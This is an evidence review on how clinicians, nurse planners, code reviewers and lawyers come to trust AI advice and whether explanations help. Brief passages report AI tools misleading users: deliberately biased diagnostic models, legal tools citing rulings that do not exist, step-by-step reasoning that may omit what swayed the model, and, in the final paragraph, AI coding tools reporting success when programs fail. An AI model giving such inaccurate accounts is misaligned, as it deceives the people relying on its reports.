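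### Local validation

A hospital can test a system on its own patients before anyone relies on it. The clinicians whom Abu Assab and colleagues interviewed in Jordan wanted this kind of testing. One of the TREWS doctors wanted to know whether the system had been built and tested on patients similar to his own.

The Singapore clinic did have local figures. Its team had lowered the tool's threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 so that the tool would miss fewer abnormal X-rays. In testing, this setting gave a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7%, and 91.3% of the X-rays that the tool labelled normal were normal. One doctor had heard at a briefing that the sensitivity was high, which reassured them that a "normal" result was probably right. But sensitivity alone can't show how likely a "normal" result is to be right, because that also depends on what share of the X-rays are abnormal.

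The doctor's reassurance depended on a figure that may no longer have applied once the tool was in use. The published figures are consistent only if about half of the X-rays in the test were abnormal. With the same mix of patients, the tool should have flagged about 61% of X-rays in the clinic, but Kuang and colleagues report that it flagged 69.8% of 587. Either the clinic's patients had more abnormalities than the test sample or the tool was raising more false alarms than before, and doctors did complain that it tended to "overcall certain things". If the whole difference came from sicker patients, about 64% of X-rays would have been abnormal, and roughly one "normal" result in seven would have been wrong instead of one in eleven. Many of the missed findings might have been minor, and radiologists were checking them all.

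### Agreement with one's own judgement

Practitioners can always compare the AI's advice with their own judgment. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed hospital clinicians about CONCERN, which uses a green, yellow or red circle to show a patient's risk of getting worse. Clinicians trusted CONCERN more when it matched their own impression of the patient and less when it didn't. For some, a mismatch reduced trust only a little because they treated the circle as one piece of information among many.

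Agreement between a practitioner and a model is good evidence when the practitioner is competent and the two judgements are independent. CONCERN's judgement is not independent of the nurse's, because the model works from nurses' records: the content and frequency of their notes, how often they take vital signs and comment on them, and which medicines they give. Its developers chose these inputs because nurses document differently when a patient worries them. So a worried nurse writes more notes, the score turns red, and the red score appears to confirm her worry. One nurse imagined using a red score as evidence that a patient needed intervention. A doctor who heard both her concern and the score might count the same observation twice.

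At Duke, alerts that matched a clinician's own thinking had the opposite effect. An emergency physician said he could bet money that whenever he ordered blood cultures, Sepsis Watch would trigger a call 60 minutes later. He was already considering infection, so the call interrupted his work without telling him anything new, and he trusted the system less. Another user might have taken the call as proof that the model was on the right track. The physician had also learned a good deal about how a black-box model behaved by watching what triggered its calls.

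If users judge a system by whether it agrees with them, one that always agreed would do very well and be useless. Agreement with a better judge is more informative, so the Singapore doctors' comparison of the AI with radiologists deserves more weight than their comparison of it with their own readings. The comparison with radiologists would be less informative if the radiologists looked at the AI's heat map before reaching their own conclusions.

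### Other people's word

Many TREWS users tried the system because a colleague or head of department had endorsed it. A doctor in Singapore had heard about a case in which the AI detected a collapsed lung and the patient got care. Another admitted to a "herd effect" and thought she might not use the tool if many others didn't.

Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, found that other people influence trust in AI more than the system's features do. They interviewed seven people who develop or manage AI systems and seven people affected by decisions made with AI, such as patients. None of the 14 took part as a professional user, so the finding doesn't apply directly to doctors or auditors. But it fits what the Singapore doctors said about radiologists. One said that radiologists had taught her to read X-rays, so their confidence in the AI made it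 more credible.

Relying on colleagues is reasonable when they have separate experience of the system or know more about the task. It is less reasonable when they are all repeating the same briefing, because ten favourable opinions are then worth little more than one. The stories colleagues share are also a biased sample, since people are more likely to repeat one about the AI catching a collapsed lung than one about it overcalling a minor shadow. One of the Singapore doctors was wary of popularity for another reason, which was that she would be the one who had to call the patient back if the advice was wrong.

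Institutional approval works in a similar way, except that a hospital or regulator can run tests that no individual doctor could. A doctor in Singapore found the tool more credible "when the whole institution has put weight behind it", because he expected the institution to have added safeguards. He was right, since the tool had regulatory approval and had gone through local validation and review. But many doctors seem to have assumed that careful checks had taken place without knowing what they were. Another doctor said that in their culture, nobody asks why when senior people give an instruction. Doctors also can't tell from approval alone whether the institution chose a tool because it helps patients or because it saves radiologists' time.

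Institutional approval does not guarantee trust either. ECG software is standard equipment in English hospitals, yet the doctors there had been told by their teachers to ignore it. When respected colleagues disagree with the institution, these doctors appear to side with their colleagues, though bad experiences with the software also led them to distrust it.

### Familiarity

New users of an AI tool can care more about explanations than experienced users of the same tool do. *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026) reports on people using an AI tool to label and summarise social media posts. All of the experienced participants brought up accuracy, reliability and familiarity with the workflow, while eight of the nine novices emphasised transparency and explanations. This is consistent with Rahman and colleagues' suggestion that intensive care staff need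 explanations most at the start. However, several of the experienced users also valued references or reasoning in the summaries. The study also compares different people rather than following the same people over time, so the experienced group may leave out those who stopped using such tools because they never came to trust them.

Familiarity can justify trust when it brings knowledge of how a system behaves. TREWS users learned this by seeing it respond to different patients, and a doctor in Singapore said that people who know AI are aware of its thresholds and limitations. A colleague replied, in effect, that experience with other AI systems was no use because she had not used them for X-rays. The danger is that people can also become comfortable with a system simply because it has been on their screens for months. Familiarity doesn't always produce trust, since the doctors who knew the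 ECG software well knew mostly bad things about it.

### The Spanish vignette experiment

Interviews can't show how much each of these grounds matters, because practitioners who can see an AI's track record usually also have colleagues' opinions and institutional approval to rely on. A vignette experiment can separate these grounds by varying the details of short written cases. In one published in 2026, 275 Spanish health professionals rated their trust in AI across 16 scenarios. The coefficients were 0.71 for familiarity, 0.64 for team consensus, 0.63 for explainability and 0.10 for the AI's stated accuracy.

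Four features with two versions each produce sixteen scenarios (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). In this design, a feature's coefficient is the average difference in trust ratings between scenarios with one version of the feature and scenarios with the other, all else being equal. An explanation therefore raised ratings about six times as much as the better accuracy figure did. This supports the weak claim that explainability raises trust.

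The average effects don't support a strict precondition, but they can't rule one out either. If the effects simply add up, a familiar system with the team's backing but no explanation gains 0.71 + 0.64 = 1.35, while an explained system with neither gains 0.63, so the other grounds would more than make up for a missing explanation. But familiarity would have the same average effect of 0.71 whether it added 0.71 in every scenario or added 1.42 when there was an explanation and nothing when there wasn't. A precondition would produce only the second pattern, and finding it requires comparing the effect of familiarity with and without an explanation.

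The small effect of accuracy is hard to reconcile with the English clinicians who said that accuracy was enough. They may have been imagining guaranteed accuracy, while a percentage in a scenario is only a claim. Familiarity and team consensus may have had large effects partly because they suggested that the system had worked well in practice. If so, professionals care about accuracy but put little faith in a stated percentage.

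The choice of accuracy levels also matters. If both versions of the AI were accurate enough to be acceptable, the difference between them might have had little effect on trust. This would fit Evite and colleagues' interviews, in which finance staff treated accuracy as a requirement for considering a system at all. Raising accuracy from 60% to 95% would presumably affect trust much more than raising it from 90% to 95%.

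Numbers can influence people in other settings. Rezaeian and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 health professionals on breast cancer decisions and found that high confidence scores from the AI substantially increased their trust, but also led to overreliance and made their diagnoses less accurate. A confidence score describes the case at hand, which may be why it has more influence than a general accuracy figure. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports that accuracy outweighed every other feature in a survey of patients. The patients could compare the AI with medical specialists, and "as good as a specialist" is easier to interpret than a percentage.

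Clinicians may also misjudge what influences them. Few doctors would tell an interviewer that their team's opinion matters more to them than whether the system is right. *Towards HCXAI* (Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, 2026) reports on six interviews and 41 questionnaires with health professionals in Navarra, Spain. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as factors in trust, although participants consistently asked for explanations too. The sample was small and self-selected, but the contrast with the vignette experiment is what one would expect if people give the reasons they think are good but act on others. It could also mean that a clinical validation study persuades them when an accuracy figure alone does not.

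### Why the studies disagree

A natural guess is that people demand explanations from systems they are imagining and stop needing them once a system is in use. The evidence doesn't divide that way:

| Study | System | Was explainability essential? | How users could check the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry and colleagues | In use | No, in the sense of understanding the model | Examine the patient |
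| *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* | In use | Nurses trusted it without understanding it | Read the chart and phone the physician |
| Schwartz and colleagues | In use | It mattered, along with accuracy | Examine the patient, who may not look ill yet |
| Kuang and colleagues | In use | Other grounds mattered more | Read the X-ray or wait for the radiologist |
| Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues | Imagined | No, if accuracy was high | Read the tracing |

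The English clinicians, who were imagining a system, did not insist on explanations, while users of CONCERN, a real system, wanted to know what its scores were based on. High stakes don't account for the pattern either. Sepsis and heart attacks can kill within hours, yet clinicians in these fields were among the least insistent on understanding the model, while the engineers at Infineon called explainability essential for predicting film thickness. Urgency may even reduce the demand for explanations, since the English clinicians pointed out that emergencies leave no time to reason about a computer's output.

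Reliance seems to depend more on whether practitioners can check the advice themselves. At the clinicians' request, TREWS raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, so a doctor at the bedside would usually find something to confirm or contradict it. Henry and colleagues think this probably contributed to trust. Doctors can also read ECGs and X-rays themselves. CONCERN, however, can turn red before the patient looks any worse, and Schwartz and colleagues note that such predictions are harder to trust because clinicians may have no objective signs to check them against.

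The Singapore study offers some support for this idea in a single workplace. Doctors who were confident at reading X-rays found the AI most valuable and were more willing to act before the radiologist's report. Less confident doctors preferred to wait, and one worried about the medicolegal consequences of a mistake. If the AI's accuracy alone had been enough, the less confident doctors should have gained the most from relying on it.

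TREWS users did not ask for explanations even when they imagined advice they couldn't check, so being able to check advice can't fully account for their reliance on AI they cannot explain. When Henry and colleagues asked what would persuade them to act on an alert before any symptoms appeared, users' suggestions included evidence from a clinical trial, or the experience of seeing someone dismiss an alert about a patient who later turned out to have sepsis.

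## Do explanations change what professionals do?

Practitioners who tell an interviewer that they need an explanation are describing what causes their own judgements, and people are often wrong about this. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

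People can also say that something influenced them when it had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave students an extract from a novel in which a baby drowns, and removed a description of the baby's messy crib from some of the copies. Removing it made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract. But 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who saw it only afterwards predicted much the same effect.

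Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain a judgement are often working out what would plausibly have caused it, rather than remembering how they made it. They therefore tend to be right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. The reasons shown with AI advice are noticeable and plausible, so a doctor will probably say they influenced her if they did, but she may also say so if they didn't.

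This evidence is limited because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their predictions were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. Shoppers and students making unimportant choices may also know less about their reasons than a cardiologist making a familiar decision. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1984 that verbal reports can be very valuable when researchers combine them with other data. For AI advice, the most useful other data come from experiments in which researchers give professionals an explanation in some cases but not others and compare the decisions.

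### Nurse scheduling with and without reasons

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 16 hospital staff. Twelve were ward managers or assistant managers, who draw up shift plans, and four were registered nurses, who work the shifts.

The prototype they tested suggests changes to the plan for a fictional ward of 22 nurses, such as giving a nurse the day off when her shift has too many staff. It adds up penalties for overstaffing, understaffing and broken rules (for example, more than five working days in a row) and looks for single changes that lower the total. For each suggestion, it displays the largest penalty reduction as the reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". This reason is faithful because it comes from the calculation that produced the advice, but it is extremely brief.

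Each participant saw one set of six suggestions with reasons and one without, in random order. They accepted or declined each suggestion while thinking aloud and wearing eye-tracking glasses. On average, they accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 of the six without. Their confidence in their decisions hardly differed either, at 5.75 and 5.69 on a seven-point scale.

Eleven of the staff nevertheless found the reasons meaningful and useful, and several said that reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. One sceptical participant said they "would definitely need" reasons. Another said yes when the moderator asked whether the explanations had helped to improve trust. But the participants' mean score on a trust questionnaire was almost the same with reasons (5.32) as without (5.35). An interviewer who had only talked to these people would have reported that explanations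 increase trust and acceptance, but neither their decisions nor their trust ratings supported this.

Across all the questionnaires in the study, people who rated the system as more explainable also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.71. But adding explanations did not noticeably raise either rating. People who liked the system probably rated it well on everything. The same tendency could account for part of the weaker correlation that Atf and Lewis found across 90 studies.

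The reasons did change where participants looked. The median share of viewing time spent on the list of suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share spent on the schedule fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Participants looked at the tracked parts of the screen for about 162 seconds on average, with or without reasons. Reading the reasons therefore seems to have replaced some of the time spent on the schedule, where a planner can see whether a change makes sense.

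Rollwagen and colleagues take this to mean that participants used the reasons as reassurance instead of checking for themselves. They may be right, but there are less worrying interpretations. The reasons made the list longer, so it took more time to read. A planner who knows that a change is meant to reduce overstaffing also knows which number to look at, and may need less time to find it. The study didn't score decisions as right or wrong, so it can't show whether spending less time on the schedule did any harm.

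The small sample is the main reason for caution. If each person's two acceptance scores were moderately correlated (say, 0.5), the results would be compatible with a true increase or decrease of almost one suggestion in six. The experiment rules out a large effect of these particular reasons on how many suggestions people accept, but not a modest one. The reasons could also have led people to choose better or worse suggestions without changing how many they accepted.

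The brevity of the reasons matters at least as much. An experienced planner learns little from "Reduction of overstaffing" that she couldn't work out from the staffing numbers above the schedule, and three participants didn't notice the reasons at all. A fuller explanation might have included how many nurses the forecast called for that day and why. Nine participants asked for this kind of explanation when they looked at the system's forecasts.

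The interview findings are less reliable than the acceptance figures. Four researchers independently coded some of the interviews, and their agreement ranged from 0.44 to 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had set a minimum of 0.67. Revising the codes did not improve agreement, so they settled their differences in a joint session and simplified the coding scheme. Their counts of positive and negative comments are therefore rough, but the acceptance figures and eye-tracking results don't depend on those counts.

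In another part of the study, more information made people less confident. Participants read forecasts of how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent, with or without a shaded band showing the uncertainty. Mean confidence was 5.00 without the band and 3.94 with it. Many participants misread the band, taking its highest point instead of its widest as the most uncertain day, and a note explaining how to read it didn't solve the problem. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Lower confidence may be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but these participants mostly hadn't understood which forecasts were uncertain.

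### Code review: more trust, less agreement

In code review, a developer reads a proposed change to a program and decides whether to accept it. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, gave 34 people nine real changes from a public collection of Python programs, along with AI recommendations from the language model GPT-4o. Everyone reviewed three changes with each of three amounts of explanation:

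| What the reviewer saw | Mean trust (out of 5) | Decisions that matched the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Only "accept" or "reject" | 3.41 | 68 of 102 (67%) |
| The recommendation and written comments | 3.77 | 91 of 102 (89%) |
| Comments plus highlighted code with detailed reasons | 3.99 | 79 of 102 (77%) |

Reviewers trusted the AI more when they had more explanation, but they did not consistently agree with it more. They went against it 34 times when they had no explanation, 11 times when they had only the comments, and 23 times when they had the fullest explanation.

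After correction for multiple comparisons, people still trusted the fullest version more than the bare recommendation, and they still agreed with the AI more when they had comments than when they had none. But the drop in agreement from comments to the fullest explanation was not statistically significant after the correction. The idea that too much explanation reduces agreement is therefore a hypothesis, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

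The responses suggest that more detailed explanations give developers more to object to. Everyone who expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning had received the fullest explanation. One reviewer found the AI's argument plausible but thought its final decision contradicted that argument, and so accepted a change the AI had recommended rejecting.

In this experiment, the AI's recommendation always matched what the project had actually decided. By that standard, every disagreement with the AI was a mistake, and the extra detail was associated with twice as many mistakes as the comments alone. The standard is imperfect, because a project may reject sound code for other reasons, and Gao and colleagues say the extra disagreement may reflect better-calibrated trust. But the experiment offers no evidence that detailed explanations help reviewers reject bad advice, because none of the advice was bad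 by that standard.

Agreement is also a poor measure of reliance when there are only two possible answers. If an AI were always right, a developer who ignored it and made the right decision two times in three would still agree with it 67% of the time. Gao and colleagues found the same rate among reviewers who saw only "accept" or "reject". Nobody in the study reviewed code without AI, so these reviewers may have relied on it a great deal or not at all.

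The reviewers also had to give a reason for each decision. They mostly mentioned readability, correctness and similar qualities of the code, and only 3.4% of the reasons referred to the AI. Yet they agreed with the AI much more often when it supplied comments. Perhaps the comments influenced them without their realising it. A less troubling possibility is that the comments pointed out faults in the code, which the reviewers then saw for themselves and gave as their reasons.

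Most reviewers probably didn't read everything they were given. The comments averaged 320 words and the detailed reasons another 473, which together take more than three minutes to read at a normal speed. People with the fullest explanation averaged 2 minutes 46 seconds on each task, including reading the code and writing their own reason. Some of the extra trust may therefore have come from seeing that a detailed explanation existed.

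The sample is only partly professional. Sixteen of the 34 participants described themselves as developers of some kind, and eight were students. The participants came from a paid research website and faced no consequences if they approved bad code. An error in the program that shuffled the tasks also made some code changes appear more often with one amount of explanation than with another, so differences between the code changes might account for part of the results.

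### Earlier experiments with clinicians

Most experiments with clinicians predate 2025 and tested older kinds of AI, mainly image classifiers and models that predict risk. They are useful evidence of how clinicians respond to explanations, but not of how good today's explanations are.

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies, selected from 778 screened articles, that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one included only two physicians.

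Some of the positive results are weaker than the count suggests. In one study, 70% of pathologists agreed that the explanations had increased their trust, which is the kind of report Nisbett and Wilson warn about. In another, 295 Taiwanese physicians were more inclined to trust and use AI if they perceived its results as explainable, which resembles the correlation in the nurse-scheduling study. We can't infer from either finding what these doctors would have done without the explanation.

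A larger review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, has the same problem with its accuracy results. It reports positive effects on clinicians' diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies. In one, the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations. Clinicians received the AI assistance and the explanations together, so these figures don't show how much the explanations added.

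In an experiment reported in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs for 16 patients. For some patients they had no extra information, for others they saw what other doctors had prescribed, and for the rest they saw an AI suggestion, either alone or with an explanation showing the importance of each input. The AI's suggestions significantly influenced the doses, but adding the explanation did not increase that influence.

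Doctors' opinions of the explanation also did not correlate with its influence on their prescriptions. This is probably the most direct evidence that clinicians' accounts are a poor guide to how explanations affect their decisions. A doctor who says an explanation was useful may still be right in another sense, for example if it helped her understand the patient or feel comfortable with a dose she would have chosen anyway.

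Later research also suggests that advice can have a strong effect on prescribing. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians examined simulated sepsis patients and prescribed fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure. After seeing an AI's suggestions, they changed at least one dose in 105 of 228 trials. That figure doesn't separate the effect of the advice from that of any explanation.

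### When the advice is wrong

Explanations would be most valuable if they helped professionals notice bad advice. In a 2023 experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA*, researchers tested this with 457 American hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, using heat maps as the explanations. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. *The Hospitalist* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

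The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians' accuracy was about 73% without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them.

The researchers also built deliberately biased models. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. A doctor who understood such a map had good reason to ignore the prediction. But the biased models reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not help them regain it.

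Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A heat map over the collarbones might look to a busy doctor like a technical quirk instead of a warning. Training might help, though the experiment didn't test it. The doctors in England had also learned from experience that their ECG software was unreliable, but the vignettes gave clinicians no chance to learn this about the model.

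Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Naiseh and others of 41 pharmacists and doctors who received AI advice about chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept advice that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect advice. In earlier interviews by Naiseh's team, practitioners sometimes skipped the explanations or used them only to confirm what they already thought.

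Experiments that include only correct advice cannot detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports one such experiment, as its researchers acknowledge, and the code-review study is another. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people accept more of it will improve their accuracy, even an empty but persuasive explanation.

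### Trust from the presence of an explanation

An explanation can raise trust without giving the user any good reason for it. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation, even of incorrect advice, can lead people to trust a system more than they should. Psychologists call an explanation "placebic" when its presence rather than its content produces the effect.

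It is hard to show that an explanation has raised trust without good reason, because a real explanation also contains information. The dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) trusted an AI's diagnoses 17.5% more when it explained them. They may have had a good reason, such as recognising the features the AI pointed out. But their trust barely varied with the AI's confidence, which the display showed them. It averaged 6.95 for high-confidence predictions and 6.96 for low-confidence ones. Their trust depended far more on whether they agreed with the AI's diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.80 when they didn't.

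The code-review experiment provides slightly better evidence, because the advice was equally good however much explanation came with it. People who saw the fullest explanation were more confident that the system worked well and that they could count on it to be correct. But a well-argued review is some evidence of competence, as it would be from a human colleague. To test whether the mere presence of an explanation raises trust, researchers would have to include explanations without useful content.

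Rollwagen and colleagues mention placebic explanations in their discussion, but this interpretation doesn't fit their own figures very well. If short, uninformative reasons worked like a placebo, they should have raised trust scores, and they did not. The shift in attention away from the schedule supports their concern better. An explanation might lead people to check less without making them feel any more trust.

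### Explanations that make advice easy to check

Explanations seem to help in some experiments and not in others. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that this is because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify that the advice is correct. They consider it largely irrelevant whether the explanation reveals how the AI reasoned.

"Improved decisions" here means complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. This standard is demanding because a team can improve on the person and still fall short of it. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a doctor 80%, a team that is right 87% of the time does better than the doctor alone, but patients would have done better still if the doctor had accepted all the AI's advice.

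Mazes illustrate how an explanation can meet the standard. Suppose a person has to solve 100 mazes. She can solve 80% of them alone, and an AI can solve 70%. The AI draws its route on each maze, so she can check whether the line crosses a wall. She accepts the 70 correct routes and tries the other 30 mazes herself, solving 24 if they are no harder for her than the rest. Together they solve 94, even though the AI is worse at the task than she is.

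The same is true in arithmetic. It takes some work to find out whether 8,633 is a prime number, but if an AI answers no and gives the factors 89 and 97, anyone with a pencil can multiply them in a minute to check. The answer would be just as certain if the AI had found the factors by luck or by a method unrelated to its explanation. An unfaithful explanation can therefore be good enough for a single decision.

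Suppose a doctor who is right about 80% of X-rays works with an AI that is right about 70%. The AI diagnoses pneumonia and highlights a cloudy area in the patient's left lung. The doctor can see the cloudiness, but it might be fluid from heart failure, and the heat map doesn't show which it is. Unlike the person with the maze, she can't quickly check whether the AI is right. If the highlighting doesn't help her separate the AI's correct diagnoses from its mistakes, she will do best by relying on her own judgement, and her accuracy may fall below 80% if the map leads her to defer to the AI.

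Fok and Weld describe two ways an explanation of the AI's reasoning can mislead in such a case. The AI may be wrong for a plausible reason, like the cloudy area that turns out to be fluid. It may also be right for a bad reason, and a doctor who notices this may reject a correct diagnosis. Even if she avoids that mistake, she still has to make the diagnosis from scratch, so the explanation saves her no time.

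Some advice in medicine is much easier to check:

| Advice | Explanation | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| This route leads out of the maze | The route, drawn on the maze | Whether the route works |
| This patient has pneumonia | A heat map over the left lung | Where the model looked |
| Don't prescribe penicillin | A dated hospital note of a severe allergic reaction | Whether the reaction is on record |
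| This patient will probably get worse tonight | High lactate and fast breathing | Whether the measurements are right |

The doctor who gets the penicillin warning can check it by opening the note, and the British judges who wanted a research tool with links to genuine cases were asking for the same kind of help. The form of an explanation matters less than the question it answers. Fok and Weld point out that a highlighted sentence from a reliable encyclopedia can prove where Einstein was born, but highlighted sentences from a film review can't prove that the critic liked the film, because the next paragraph may say the opposite.

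### How well the evidence supports the thesis

Fok and Weld support their thesis with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanation did not allow people to verify the AI's advice, and the human and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In five, people could use the explanation to verify the advice, and the team outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone. In the remaining three, the team outperformed both even though the explanation did not help people verify the advice. However, it also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

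The pattern may be so clean partly because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Someone who did not know the results might have classified a few of the explanations differently. Few of the tasks were professional. The five successes came from mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, while the failures include predicting incomes and whether defendants will reoffend. People and AI might simply work better together on tasks with definite answers.

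More recent evidence from outside the professions is consistent with this. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found that 23 experienced trivia players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question.

The thesis also fits some of the results with professionals. The explanation "reduction of overstaffing" gave nurse managers little help in checking a suggestion, and it did not change how many they accepted. Comments on code often name a particular fault that a developer can look for, and people who got comments agreed more often with correct advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment in which marks on X-rays made emergency and internal medicine physicians more accurate but did not significantly help radiologists. A mark shows a less experienced doctor where to look, but a radiologist would probably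 have looked there anyway. None of these studies was designed to test the thesis, and each result has other possible explanations.

Fok and Weld recognise that verification is often partial. A correct route proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that runs into a wall doesn't prove that it has none. They expect that a drawing of 90% of the route out would still save enough effort to be useful. They also expect that someone trying to work out which of three exits is nearest would be helped by seeing the shortest routes to all three, but not by seeing the route to only one. A doctor choosing between treatments is in much the same position, because reasons for one drug can't show that it is better than the others.

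The most important exception is an explanation that exposes a fatal flaw. If it shows that a model diagnosed lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, the doctor has reason to distrust the diagnosis even without being able to verify it. Fok and Weld accept that this can happen, but think such obvious errors are rare. In the *JAMA* experiment, heat maps did not help clinicians even when they pointed to bones, an obvious error. People may do better when the explanation shows that the model relied on information they already know is false, such as a blood pressure reading from a cuff that had slipped.

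Explanations can also be useful without producing complementary performance, for example by letting a planner reach the same decision in half the time. Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help developers find faults, auditors check compliance, and users learn over time what a system can do. A faithful explanation of the San Diego alert might not help a nurse that night, but after 50 alerts she might notice that the system overreacts to patients with lung disease.

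### Relying on advice that nobody can check yet

Professionals must often act on predictions they cannot yet verify. No explanation can prove that a patient will develop sepsis within four hours or that a borrower will repay a loan. Two borrowers may look identical on paper, and one may repay while the other defaults.

Fok and Weld object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which counts accepting advice as appropriate only if the advice turns out to be right. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and follows the AI in the one case in 100,000 where it is wrong, she has relied on it inappropriately under the usual definition. Fok and Weld prefer to judge her strategy, and to call reliance appropriate when she could expect the AI to do better than she would. They compare only how often the person and the AI are right. If their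 standard also considered how much harm different errors do, a nurse who calls the doctor about every sepsis alert could be relying on the system sensibly.

Such a strategy relies mostly on information about the system's past performance, especially in similar cases. An explanation of the individual prediction can add to this when the practitioner knows something the system doesn't, such as why the patient is breathing fast.

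## What counts as an explanation when a language model gives the advice?

A language model writes its answer one fragment of text at a time, choosing each fragment as a likely continuation of everything before it. If a lawyer asks why it gave that answer, it writes the reasons in the same way, and nothing in the process guarantees that they match what produced the answer. It can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. A SHAP chart simplifies the model it explains, but a fixed procedure calculates its numbers from that model's predictions.

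Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed American public defenders, who represent defendants too poor to hire a lawyer. One described asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split but that one court accepts the defence under certain conditions, and cite the case. The defender then reads the case and finds no such ruling in it.

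An answer like this can come with three kinds of explanation:

- **Stated reasons** are the model's prose account of why the answer is right, such as the remark that the courts are split.
- **Visible reasoning** is the step-by-step text that some models produce before the answer, and that some products show to the user.
- **Cited sources** are documents that exist outside the model, such as a judgment, a statute or a line of code.

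A lawyer can check a model's stated reasons and visible reasoning for gaps in the logic, but the model wrote both. Sound logic will not help her if the case they discuss does not exist. Only the cited source lets her compare the answer with something the model did not write.

Visible reasoning can leave out what influenced the model's answer, because the model writes it the same way it writes everything else. This is easy to miss because visible reasoning looks more like a record of how the model reached its answer than other kinds of explanation do. For example, if a lawyer's question hints at the answer she hopes for, the hint might sway the model without appearing in the steps.

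Citations can be unfaithful as well. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points to research on correct answers whose citations are unreliable or were fitted to the conclusion afterwards. This matters less for a single decision, because if the case supports the claim, the lawyer can rely on it however the model came to cite it.

### What engineers and lawyers ask for

Software engineers make the most explicit demand for sources. Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026), in *What Should I Do?*, drew up 35 guidelines for using AI from the written survey answers of 860 engineers at Microsoft. A year later, 258 other engineers at Microsoft, GitHub and Pfizer rated them. Excluding those who were unsure, 98% wanted to adopt a guideline to use AI to understand unfamiliar code, provided that its explanations link to their sources. One engineer often has to tell the AI, "show me the source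 behind claim X", to find out where to look in the code.

The engineers also wanted to keep control over the AI's work. Of those surveyed, 94% supported a guideline that AI should work in small steps and hold consequential changes for human sign-off, and 83% wanted to bar AI from certifying the quality of its own output.

The engineers gave up nothing by agreeing to these guidelines, and neither did the Emory clinicians who voted unanimously for transparency. Only about 8% of those invited at Microsoft responded. The respondents did not approve everything, though, since just 61% wanted to limit AI's role in mentoring. A harder problem is that the most popular demand, at 99%, combined cited evidence with clear statements of assumptions, reasoning, scope and uncertainty, so we can't tell whether engineers would be content with the evidence alone.

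Engineers can also test many claims without reading any explanation. Some use automated builds to catch an AI that reports success when the program doesn't work. Lawyers can't test a legal argument by running it, so they have to read it.

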